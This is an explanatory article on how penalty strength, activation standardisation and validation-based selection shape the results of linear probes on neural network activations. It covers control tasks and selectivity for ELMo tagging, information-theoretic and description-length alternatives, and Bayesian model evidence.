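# How penalty strength, standardisation and validation-based selection affect what probing studies can claim

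## What a probe is and which choices go into fitting one

A probe is a small supervised model that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network to predict some property of the network's input or output. The activations are the numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input, or for one token (a word or a piece of a word) of a text. In the language model Llama-2-7B, they form a vector of 4,096 numbers per token. Training the probe does not change the network. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the products and add a constant. The probe uses the result directly as its prediction for a quantity, such as a person's year of birth, and converts it into a probability for a class, such as noun or verb.

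Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces probing to studies of word embeddings from 2015 and a parallel proposal in computer vision in 2016. The method appealed to researchers because the vectors inside a network are opaque, while a probe's score is easy to read. By 2026 probes had also become components of larger systems. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) use probes to estimate, before a language model starts writing, whether it will solve a given mathematics problem. A router can then send the problem to the cheapest model that is likely to succeed.

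A probe's score depends on the activations, but also on how strongly the researcher penalises large weights, whether they rescale the activations first, and which measure they use to choose among candidate probes. Papers often leave these choices to an appendix, although each can change the probe's direction in activation space.

### Training, validation and test sets

A typical study divides its labelled examples into three sets. The researchers fit the weights on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings such as the penalty or the layer, and score the chosen probe on the test set. If they choose the settings and score the probe on the same data, the score comes out too high, an error statisticians call selection bias.

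How researchers split the examples into sets also matters. Paganelli and colleagues took 3,000 English problems, translated them into nine other languages, and sampled five answers per problem and language from each of eight model configurations. The probe predicts the share of correct answers from the activations at the last token of the prompt. They split the data 70/15/15 by problem, so the Swahili version of a training problem cannot appear in the test set.

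Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) took the same care with fiction in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They had four open models write 500 stories each. Another language model marked 23,355 events in the stories and labelled each by whether something changes within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. The probe uses the activations at the end of one event to predict the labels of the events that follow. For each model, 300 whole stories went to training, 100 to validation and 100 to testing.

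When data are scarcer, researchers rotate which examples they use to fit the probe, choose its penalty and test it. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probe the activations that arise while a model reasons step by step. They copy one such activation vector into a second run, where the prompt asks only for the answer, and label the vector by whether that run then answers correctly. They split the questions into five groups, called folds, and score each fold with a probe fitted to the other four. They choose that probe's penalty by a smaller cross-validation within those four folds. This procedure is called nested cross-validation, and it ensures that no example helps to choose the probe that scores it. Because vectors from one chain of reasoning resemble each other, all vectors from a question stay in one fold.

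### From a good score to a claim about the network

When a probe scores well, authors usually write that the network "encodes" the property. Belinkov states the inference more plainly as "the model has learned information relevant for the property". Such wording can express three different claims, which need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that a probe of a stated kind predicts it from the activations on examples outside its training set. Even this claim depends on the probe and the dataset as well as the network. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, illustrate this with probes for demographic attributes such as gender. They measure success by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. Suppose that only 30% of the sentences contain a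 marker, such as "he" or "she", and that the probe handles those perfectly. In 49% of the pairs, neither sentence has a marker and the probe can only guess, so under their model the AUC cannot exceed about 0.755. On a dataset where every sentence has a marker, the same probe on the same network would reach 1.0. A low score can therefore mean either that the network holds little information about the attribute or that few of the test sentences contained a marker.

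Claiming that the network learned the property in training requires more evidence than a successful probe. Even a network with random weights passes on a scrambled version of its input, and a probe can often recover some of it. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes on randomised networks recovered a good deal, so this claim should be accompanied by a comparison with an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. The probe may also have learned the mapping by itself. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which replace the real labels with random ones.

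A probe's score on held-out data cannot show whether the network uses the information, because that is a causal question. Researchers have to test for use case by case, by changing the activations and observing the output. Belinkov reports two such experiments with contrasting results. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a language model's activations along a probe's gradients, and the model improved on examples that test subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the activations, and found that a high probe score did not always go with a large loss in the model's own performance.

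The story experiment shows that a probe can decode an event type without beating text-only predictors or giving control over what the model writes. In all four models, the types of at least four future events were decodable, but the probes had a clear advantage over predictors that had only the text so far for just one of them, the next event. Jung and colleagues then pushed the activations along a probe's direction while a model wrote. Strong pushes changed the share of social events as intended in OLMo but gave no comparable control in Gemma, even though the next event was at least as decodable in Gemma.

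### The penalty

The simplest probe for a quantity is ordinary least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest sum of squared errors. With thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred examples, many weight vectors fit the training data equally well, some of them with enormous entries. A ridge probe adds a cost for large weights. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, write its objective in the standard form:

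Σᵢ (w·aᵢ + b − fᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

Here aᵢ is the activation vector of example i, fᵢ is the true value, w is the vector of weights, b is the constant and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The penalty strength is λ, and setting λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares. The penalty does not apply to b.

For two classes, with labels yᵢ of +1 and −1, the usual choice is penalised logistic regression:

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·aᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

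Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAPTOR*, a paper on logistic probes with a tuned penalty, why a probe may need a penalty to have a finite solution. Labelled activations are often nearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can put almost all examples of one class on one side. If the separation is complete, each doubling of w and b lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best and the result of an unpenalised fit depends on where the optimiser stops. Any λ above zero ensures a finite solution.

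### Why the same C is a weaker penalty on more data

Many probing papers report C instead of λ. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, C is the inverse of the penalty strength, so smaller values penalise more. According to the documentation for *LogisticRegression*, C defaults to 1.0 and the penalty is on unless the user sets C to infinity, so researchers who never considered a penalty have probably used one.

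C and λ also differ in how they depend on the amount of data. The software minimises

C Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·aᵢ + b))) + (1/2)‖w‖²

with a loss summed over examples, where the logistic objective above takes an average. The logistic-loss code in diffprivlib, a privacy library built on scikit-learn, has the same form: a summed loss plus a penalty with strength 1/C. Every new example adds to the sum while the penalty term stays as it was. Mehrafarin and Konstas give the conversion, which in the notation used here is C = 1/(λn). At C = 1, a training set of 100 examples has λ = 0.01 and a set of 10,000 has λ = 0.0001. A study that holds C = 1 across datasets of different sizes has compared probes under different relative penalties.

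That need not be a mistake, since the data arguably should count for more when there is more of it. Gao and colleagues hold C constant on purpose. After choosing λ on the validation set, they refit the probe on the training and validation data together and multiply λ by the ratio of the old sample size to the new, about 0.8 with their split. Their untuned baseline uses λ = 1/n, which is equivalent to C = 1, the scikit-learn default. Across six models and six datasets, tuning raised accuracy over this baseline by 3.5 percentage points on average over all layers, and by 3.1 points at the layer with the best validation accuracy.

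Ridge software has the same problem under another name. Paganelli and colleagues try penalties from 10 to 100,000 on a squared error summed over 2,100 training prompts, so their value of 10 amounts to about 0.005 per example. Jung and colleagues try values from 0.01 to 100 on an averaged logistic loss, so their value of 10 is already per example. The penalties can't be converted exactly because the two losses differ, but the same number clearly represents very different strengths.

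### Loud and quiet directions

Ridge does not shrink all weights equally. To see where it acts, describe the activations by their principal directions, which are axes in activation space along which the data are uncorrelated, ordered by how much the data vary. Call z an example's centred position along one such axis. Because the axes are uncorrelated, the ridge objective splits into a separate small problem for each axis: minimise Σ(wz − f)² + λw². Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by n gives the weight that Emneby and colleagues derive:

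w = cov / (variance + λ/n)

The covariance is between the position on the axis and the target, and the variance is that of the position. The penalty's effect depends on the size of λ/n relative to this variance. The penalty has little effect where the data vary a lot, but λ/n makes up most of the denominator where they vary little.

This example uses n = 8,000 and λ = 10,000, the values in Emneby and colleagues' probe for birth years in Llama-2-7B, so λ/n = 1.25. Its two directions are invented. The signal direction has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target. The quiet direction has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.000112, about what chance alone tends to produce in a sample of this size if the target has variance 1. The resulting weights are below, in the original units of the activations.

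| Fit | Signal direction | Quiet direction | Quiet ÷ signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.25 | 1.12 | 4.5 |
| λ = 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.00009 | 0.0005 |
| λ = 10,000, both directions standardised first | 0.11 | 0.50 | 4.5 |

Without a penalty, the probe gives the low-variance direction more than four times the weight of the real signal, because the formula divides a tiny covariance by an even smaller variance. The probe's weight vector then lies 77 degrees away from the signal, whereas adding the penalty aligns it almost exactly with the signal.

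This barely affects the predictions. The quiet direction accounts for about 0.01% of the target's variance in the sample and the signal for 25%, so the unpenalised probe predicts well even though its weight vector points in a different direction from the signal. Its mean squared error on the training data is even slightly lower, 0.750 against 0.764. The difference in direction may not matter to someone who only wants predictions, but it is a problem for anyone who reads the weight vector as the network's direction for birth years or edits activations along it.

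Ridge does not simply favour high-variance directions. Emneby and colleagues point out that a very large λ makes the weights proportional to each direction's covariance with the target, so a direction with huge variance but no relation to the target gets a weight of zero.

### What standardisation undoes

Many studies standardise activations before fitting (the last row of the table), subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Researchers compute both statistics on the training set alone and reuse them for validation and test data, so that no information from those sets leaks into training. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, note that most earlier work trained probes on raw activations. They standardise because variances differ considerably between layers, which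 can interfere with optimisation and with comparisons between layers. They add that standardising cannot change whether a concept is linearly separable, since every probe on raw activations has an exact equivalent on standardised ones.

Standardising leaves the set of possible probes unchanged, but it affects which one fitting selects because the penalty depends on the units of the features. Mehrafarin and Konstas want this effect. They say the scaling makes the penalty treat all dimensions alike and keeps a few high-variance ones from dominating. Gao and colleagues give much the same reason.

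Because standardising treats all dimensions alike, it also removes the penalty's protection against large weights on low-variance directions. In the example, standardising divides the signal direction by 2 and the low-variance direction by 0.01, so both have variance 1, with covariances of 0.5 and 0.0112. Ridge then divides each covariance by 1 + 1.25, which shrinks both weights by the same factor of 2.25. Converting back to the original units divides the weights by the standard deviations again, and the low-variance direction again has the larger weight. The penalised probe therefore points in the same direction as the unpenalised one. Gao and colleagues and Jung and colleagues both make this conversion when they turn a probe into a direction for steering a model, because the direction has to work on raw activations.

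The exact result requires uncorrelated coordinates, but in practice researchers standardise individual neurons, which are correlated. If two neurons have a correlation of 0.999, each has variance 1 after standardising, but the direction in which they rise together has variance 1.999 and the direction in which they differ has variance 0.001. With λ/n = 1.25, ridge keeps 62% of the unpenalised weight along the first direction and 0.08% along the second. So on real activations, standardisation reduces but does not eliminate ridge's tendency to shrink weights more along low-variance directions, and how much of that tendency remains depends on the correlations in the layer.

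Even a well-tuned probe's weights need not resemble the difference between the classes, because a classifier can give weight to a neuron merely to cancel noise in another. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the weights of 150 standardised, tuned probes with a vector almost identical to the class difference. The median cosine similarity was 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other, where 1 would mean the same direction. They therefore used class means rather than probe weights for their interventions.

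### What AUC, MSE and the Brier score reward

Fitting probes with different penalty strengths produces several candidates, and researchers use a metric to choose one. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the predicted and true values. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score or adding 10 to each leaves it unchanged. The Brier score is the MSE between predicted probabilities and outcomes coded as 1 or 0.

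Paganelli and colleagues construct a small example to show how AUC and the Brier score differ. Half of the problems are easy, and a model solves them 75% of the time. The other half are hard, and it solves them 25% of the time. One probe outputs the true rates, 0.75 for easy problems and 0.25 for hard ones, while an overconfident probe outputs 1 and 0. Both probes rank every easy problem above every hard one, so both have an AUC of 0.75. But the accurate probe has a better Brier score, 0.188 against 0.25, where lower is better.

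But a probe that outputs 0.5 for every problem also has a Brier score of 0.25, even though it can't distinguish between problems and has an AUC of 0.5. The Brier score depends on both the ranking and the scale of a probe's outputs. Separating the two also requires a measure of calibration, such as the average gap between predicted and observed success rates. That gap is zero for the constant probe and 0.25 for the overconfident one.

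The same split between ranking and calibration appears in their real data. They trained one probe for the model Qwen3-4B on English prompts and another on an equal number of prompts spread over ten languages, then tested both on the nine languages other than English. The AUCs were close, at 0.729 for the English probe and 0.741 for the multilingual one, but the calibration errors were 0.125 and 0.043. A router subtracts a cost from each predicted probability and picks the model with the highest remainder, so if a probe ranks problems well but inflates their probabilities, the router will send problems to the wrong model.

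The metric also affects which penalty is selected. A stronger penalty usually pulls predictions towards the average, which changes MSE and the Brier score but changes AUC only if the ranking of examples changes. If the target in the two-direction example were a yes-or-no label, then after standardising, each λ would shrink both weights by the same factor. Every candidate would rank the examples identically, so AUC would tie across the grid and the penalty would depend on the tie-breaking rule. Real activations rarely produce such an exact tie, but accuracy on a small validation set changes in coarse steps. Theodoridis and colleagues select on 50 validation images per class, so in a two-class task one image changes accuracy by a percentage point.

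### Practice in 2026

Six studies from 2026 each make these choices differently. When penalties tie, Jung and colleagues take the stronger one and Paganelli and colleagues the weaker. Paganelli and colleagues also report that they chose penalties by AUC in an early comparison of which model should supply the activations, then retrained everything with the Brier score for their reported results. Jung and colleagues select by average precision, a ranking measure whose chance level is the share of positive examples. Emneby and colleagues depart furthest from custom. They choose λ by intervention loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the correct one after an edit along the probe's direction, so they select for whether the network uses that direction, while the other studies select for decodability. Theodoridis and colleagues sweep the optimiser's learning rate instead of a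 penalty, which can also limit how large the weights grow, though less transparently.

| Study | Settings tried | Selection metric and tie rule | Standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emneby and colleagues | Logarithmic grid of about a dozen λ values, summed loss | Lowest intervention loss; no train/test split | Centring only |
| Paganelli and colleagues | 10 to 100,000 in steps of ten, summed loss | Validation Brier score; ties to the smaller penalty | Training-set mean and standard deviation |
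| Jung and colleagues | 0.01 to 100 in steps of ten, averaged loss | Validation average precision; ties to the larger penalty and, between layers, to the earlier one | Training-set mean and standard deviation |
| Mehrafarin and Konstas | 0.0001 to 1,000 in steps of ten, averaged loss | Mean AUC in nested cross-validation | Mean and standard deviation of each probe's own training set |
| Gao and colleagues | λ tuned per model, layer and concept, averaged loss | Validation accuracy, then a refit at constant C | Training-set mean and standard deviation |
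| Theodoridis and colleagues | Learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.5 | Validation accuracy; average of ten repeats | Training-set mean and standard deviation |

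## Part-of-speech tags in ELMo and the first control tasks

ELMo is a 2018 language model that many systems used to get word vectors. It computes a vector for each word from its spelling, then passes the vectors through two recurrent layers that mix in information from the rest of the sentence. Several groups trained probes on those layers to predict each word's part-of-speech tag, which is its grammatical class in the sentence. Even simple probes got about 97% of the tags right.

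Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* whether such a score was evidence about ELMo at all. If a network's activations preserve the whole sentence, a flexible enough probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task from them. Hewitt's blog post about the paper, *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019), compares this to training an object classifier on a camera's pictures, which nobody takes as evidence that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

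### A random tag for every word

Hewitt and Liang were mainly worried about memorisation. Many words take the same tag almost everywhere, so a probe that can tell which word a vector belongs to can score well by remembering each word's usual tag. To measure how much a probe can memorise, they built a control task. They drew one random tag for each distinct word, keeping the overall tag frequencies about the same, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. With three words, the result might look like this:

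| Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | verb |
| dog | noun | adverb |
| run | verb in "they run", noun in "a run" | preposition, always |

ELMo cannot have learned in training that "dog" is an adverb, because the control task assigned that tag at random after ELMo was trained. The probe has to learn each word's tag from its own training labels, and the tag for "dog" does not help it predict the tag for "run". It only needs ELMo to supply a vector that identifies the word.

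Even a probe that perfectly memorises the training set scores below 100% on the control task, because for words missing from that set it can do no better than guess the most common tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives the ceiling as 1 minus the product of the share of unseen words and the error rate of that guess. If 3% of the words in the evaluation text are unseen and the guess is wrong 87% of the time, the ceiling is 97.4%.

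Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A selective probe predicts the real tags well and the random ones badly. They also built a control task for dependency edge prediction, in which the probe must find the word that a given word grammatically depends on. This control task gives each distinct word one of three fixed rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Belinkov notes that the method suits properties of words, but that it is less clear how to extend it to properties of whole sentences. Sentences seldom recur, so a probe has little chance to memorise a label for each.

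### The sweep

The text came from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus with 45 tags and 39,832 training sentences. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with small neural networks that have one or two hidden layers. Their default was 1,000 hidden units, no dropout and no penalty. Starting from there, they varied one setting at a time:

- They cut the hidden layer to between 2 and 45 units. For linear probes, they limited the rank of the weight matrix to the same values, which forces all the information through that many numbers.
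- They applied dropout, which randomly switches off part of the probe's input and hidden units during training, with probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8.
- They trained on 4,000 or 400 sentences.
- They added weight decay, another name for a penalty on squared weights, with strengths from 0.01 to 10.
- They stopped training early, after as few as 1,500 steps instead of 100,000.

The table gives their tagging results on ELMo's first layer, in per cent.

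| Probe | Setting | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | Dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Accuracy on the real tags varies by half a percentage point across these six probes, while accuracy on the random tags varies by 29 points. The hidden-layer probe with dropout has the highest accuracy on the real tags but also memorises the most, so a researcher who selected by real-tag accuracy would pick the least selective probe in the table.

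Validation accuracy doesn't distinguish these probes because validation sentences mostly contain words from the training sentences. A probe that has memorised "dog" as a noun will also tag it correctly in a new sentence. Researchers usually regularise a probe to shrink the gap between its training and validation scores, but memorising words raises both scores, so there is little gap to shrink. This may be why dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did little to make the hidden-layer probes selective on tagging.

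Smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and weight decay each reduced memorisation without much loss of tagging accuracy, but only at some settings. Early stopping had little effect on tagging. The methods that helped with tagging did not always help with dependency edges. Training on fewer sentences greatly reduced accuracy on edges, while a weight decay of 0.1 raised the one-hidden-layer probe's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%.

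Hewitt and Liang picked one setting per probe by hand, with no rule for trading accuracy against selectivity. For dependency edges, they chose a weight decay of 0.01 for the bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, which gave 91.0% accuracy and a selectivity of 7.9. Dropout of 0.4 gave 90.4% accuracy and a selectivity of 16.7. A reader who valued selectivity more would have chosen dropout, contrary to the paper's general conclusion about it. The paper also gives conflicting sizes for the hidden-layer tagging probe, 10 units in the results table and 45 in the text.

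They also used the same development set to decide when to stop training, choose the settings and report the scores, which risks selection bias. A later replication suggests that this bias did not produce the main result. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated the tagging experiment with the same code but scored the probes on the separate test set. Cutting a single hidden layer from 1,000 units to 50 lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 82.0% on the control tags, but only from 97.7% to 97.6% on the real tags.

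### Which layer of ELMo is better at parts of speech?

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), as probes in earlier studies had. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0), and the one-hidden-layer probe showed the same reversal, with selectivity of 8.8 on the second layer and 4.5 on the first. These results weaken the inference many readers would draw from accuracy alone, that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

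They suggest that the probe tags more accurately from the first layer because that layer is closer to the input, which makes the word itself easier to recognise. The blog post adds that the numbers are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it.

Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the linear probe's control accuracy, which was 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. From the first layer to the second, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the real tags and 6.0 points on the random ones, so selectivity rose by 5.4 points. The second layer had higher selectivity despite lower tagging accuracy because words were harder to recognise from it. This supports a claim about how the probe reaches its score, but it does not show that the second layer holds more information about parts of speech.

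The reversal also depended on the task and the probe. For dependency edges, the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2), while the hidden-layer probe was more selective on the second.

Voita and Titov found that accuracy does not reliably rank the two ELMo layers when the probe has two hidden layers. The first layer scored higher with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%), and the second scored higher with another (97.48% against 97.38%).

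### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues rejected Hewitt and Liang's starting question. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the tag. Let T be the tag and R the activation vector. H(T) is the entropy of the tag, its uncertainty in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known. A probe q can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so its average log loss, H_q(T | R), gives a lower bound on the information:

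I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A probe that predicts better gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. The view also implies that "the representation encodes the tags" and "the probe learned the task" are not rival explanations.

They also defend memorisation. Knowing a language includes knowing many facts about individual words, so favouring probes that memorise poorly seems arbitrary to them. Control tasks also differ from language in that they give an ambiguous word such as "love" the same tag everywhere, and a lookup table with no trained weights solves them as well as possible.

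Hewitt and Liang noticed that their hidden-layer probe often tagged singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. They suspected that a flexible probe combines separate cues, such as a plural-looking ending and a sign that the word is a proper noun, into a distinction that ELMo may not make. The linear probe made this error less often, but it was worse at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". Pimentel and colleagues reply that the hidden-layer probe makes fewer errors overall, so it is less likely to mislead.

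Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, and proposed control functions. A control function c leaves the labels alone and removes information from the activations. Theirs replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the word, which discards everything the network has added from the sentence. The gain is the information lost by this replacement:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

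They estimated the gain for the language model BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural probes with randomly drawn settings, kept the one with the lowest validation loss and measured its loss on the test set. In English, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with BERT's vectors and 0.39 bits with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. It did better at labelling dependency relations, where the gain was positive in every language but never much above 12%.

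In Turkish, the estimated gain for tags was −0.13 bits. A true gain cannot be negative, because replacing a vector with less informative data cannot add information. The negative value means the BERT probe was further from the best possible predictor than the fastText probe. So even with the best of 50 probes, the estimate depends on how well the search and training went as well as on the information in the vectors.

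Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, under their theory, if BERT gives every sentence a distinct set of vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then measure how far tags depend on context in a language, and would reveal nothing about BERT. Networks differ in how easily a probe can extract the information, but Pimentel and colleagues leave it to others to define this ease.

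### How far the two criteria agree

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two sides. They split a probe's loss into parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the gap between the probe's predictions and the best possible predictions from R. A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well, so they consider Hewitt and Liang's distinction valid. They then compare selectivity, measured in log loss instead of accuracy, with the gain from a control function. Up to a constant, each equals the information in the activations plus an error term that combines two such gaps. They conclude that the two criteria are nearly equivalent if the randomisation is perfect.

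The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations, which is not true of the original control task. Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word, and the activations identify the word, so a probe can predict 92.8% of the labels. The proof applies to an idealised control task in which nothing can be memorised.

The experiments support the equivalence only weakly. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish, using more than 10,000 combinations of settings, and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The rank correlation was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. They call this high agreement because accuracy and log loss, two measures of the same comparison, correlated about as weakly. The result can equally mean that all of these measures give unstable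 rankings when thousands of probes perform almost alike. Belinkov's review cites the study as showing near-equivalence in practice as well as in theory, but the correlations are too low to support the practical claim.

The criteria agreed better on broad recommendations. By both, a small weight decay, such as 0.01, was better than larger values. Smaller probes tended to do better, but one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than a linear probe on both criteria. Linear probes had been the most selective in Hewitt and Liang's experiments on ELMo, so the best probe size seems to vary with the network and dataset.

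### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang treat control accuracy as a measure of the probe's own capacity. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They compared two ordinary probes with a method in which GPT-2 itself predicts the tag. For this method, they froze GPT-2's weights and trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens. They gave all three methods real tags and control tags, first with GPT-2's trained weights and then with random ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

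| Method | Trained: real | Trained: control | Random: real | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Hidden-layer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods when random weights replaced the trained ones, and for prompting it nearly collapsed, so it does not measure only the probe. Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three on the trained network, but it does best in the comparison with random weights because it learns almost nothing from an untrained network.

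Randomising weights can also raise control accuracy. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's recurrent layers with untrained ones, the linear probe's control accuracy rose from 71.2% to 75.7%. They had kept ELMo's trained word vectors as the input, and the untrained layers evidently left the words easy to recognise. Li and colleagues, by contrast, reset all of GPT-2's weights.

Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes trained on the same activations, as in the sweep, than for comparing layers or networks. A difference in selectivity between layers or networks may reflect how easily the probe can recognise words, as it did for the two layers of ELMo.

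### Description length

Voita and Titov proposed measuring how much effort it takes to achieve a probe's score. They imagine a sender who knows the activations and the tags, and who must send the tags in as few bits as possible to a receiver who knows only the activations. If both have the same probe, a tag to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so better predictions make the message shorter. But the receiver does not have the trained probe at the start, so the description length is the total number of bits needed to convey both the probe and the tags.

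Their online code conveys the probe without sending its weights. The sender transmits the first block of t₁ tags with a uniform code, which costs log₂ K bits per tag when there are K possible tags. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode another block, and continue until all n tags have arrived. If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, the length is

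L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(tags tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1. Every term in the sum scores a probe on examples that it has not yet seen.

An invented example shows what counting bits adds to accuracy. Suppose there are 80 tags of four kinds, and encoding each of the first 10 takes 2 bits. With one network's activations, the probe learns the pattern from those 10 and gives the correct tag a probability of 0.9 from then on, for a total of about 31 bits. With another network's activations, the probe keeps guessing, at 2 bits per tag, until it has seen 40 examples. It then also reaches 0.9, for a total of about 86 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the second network's activations make the pattern harder to learn.

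For ELMo, Voita and Titov used eleven block ends, from 0.1% of the 950,028 training tokens up to all of them, each about twice the one before. These are the results for a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| Activations | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Code: real | Code: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before the recurrent layers | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
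| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the word vectors, the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones, but the code for the real tags is much shorter. The probe reaches its high accuracy on random tags only after seeing a lot of data. Voita and Titov repeated this with ten probe sizes. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, while the code was shorter for the real tags for all ten.

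The code for the real tags is shorter on ELMo's first layer than on its second, again in all ten settings, so description length agrees with the earlier accuracy results and not with selectivity. Both real and random tags are harder to learn from the second layer, but the increase in code length is much larger for random tags. Selectivity subtracts the score on random tags from the score on real tags, so it favours the second layer.

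Voita and Titov conclude that their method needs no search for probe settings. This holds for the comparisons they made, but less so for the code lengths themselves. On the first layer, the code length across the ten settings ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits for the real tags and from 477 to 790 kilobits for the control tags.

They also tried a variational code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It treats each weight as uncertain and adds two code lengths, one for describing how the weights differ from a distribution agreed in advance and one for the tags given those weights. The first length works as a penalty, and in their version it removes hidden units that help too little to justify the bits needed to describe them. The probes on ELMo's first layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The probe for real tags shrank to 55 and 35 units,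 and the probe for control tags to 272 and 260. Hewitt and Liang had searched by hand for a hidden layer small enough to discourage memorisation, whereas the variational code sets the size during training.

### Model evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, select probes with a related quantity from Bayesian statistics. They read a penalty as a prior, a statement of which weights are plausible before anyone has seen the labels. A squared-weight penalty corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, and a stronger penalty to a narrower bell. In scikit-learn's logistic regression, C is the variance of that prior. The model evidence is the probability of the training labels, averaged over all weights in proportion to the prior:

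evidence = ∫ p(labels | activations, w) p(w) dw

An ordinary fit uses only the best weights, but the evidence is the probability of the labels averaged over all the weights the prior allows, including those that fit badly. Suppose a loose prior is spread evenly over 1,000 weight vectors, one of which gives the labels a probability of 0.5 while the others give zero. The evidence is then 0.0005. A tight prior spread evenly over 10 vectors, one of which gives the labels a probability of 0.2 while the others give zero, has an evidence of 0.02. This is 40 times higher, although the best fit is worse. If the prior is so tight that none of the weights it allows fit the labels, the evidence falls again.

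As the penalty weakens, the fitted probe's cross-entropy on the training data can only improve, but the evidence can fall. Immer and colleagues plotted both against weight decay for linear probes on BERT's vectors for German words. With too little weight decay, the gap between training and test cross-entropy widened and the evidence fell. Because the evidence is computed from the training data alone, a researcher can use it to choose the penalty without a validation set. The software can also adjust weight decay continuously to raise the evidence, so the researcher doesn't need a grid of penalties.

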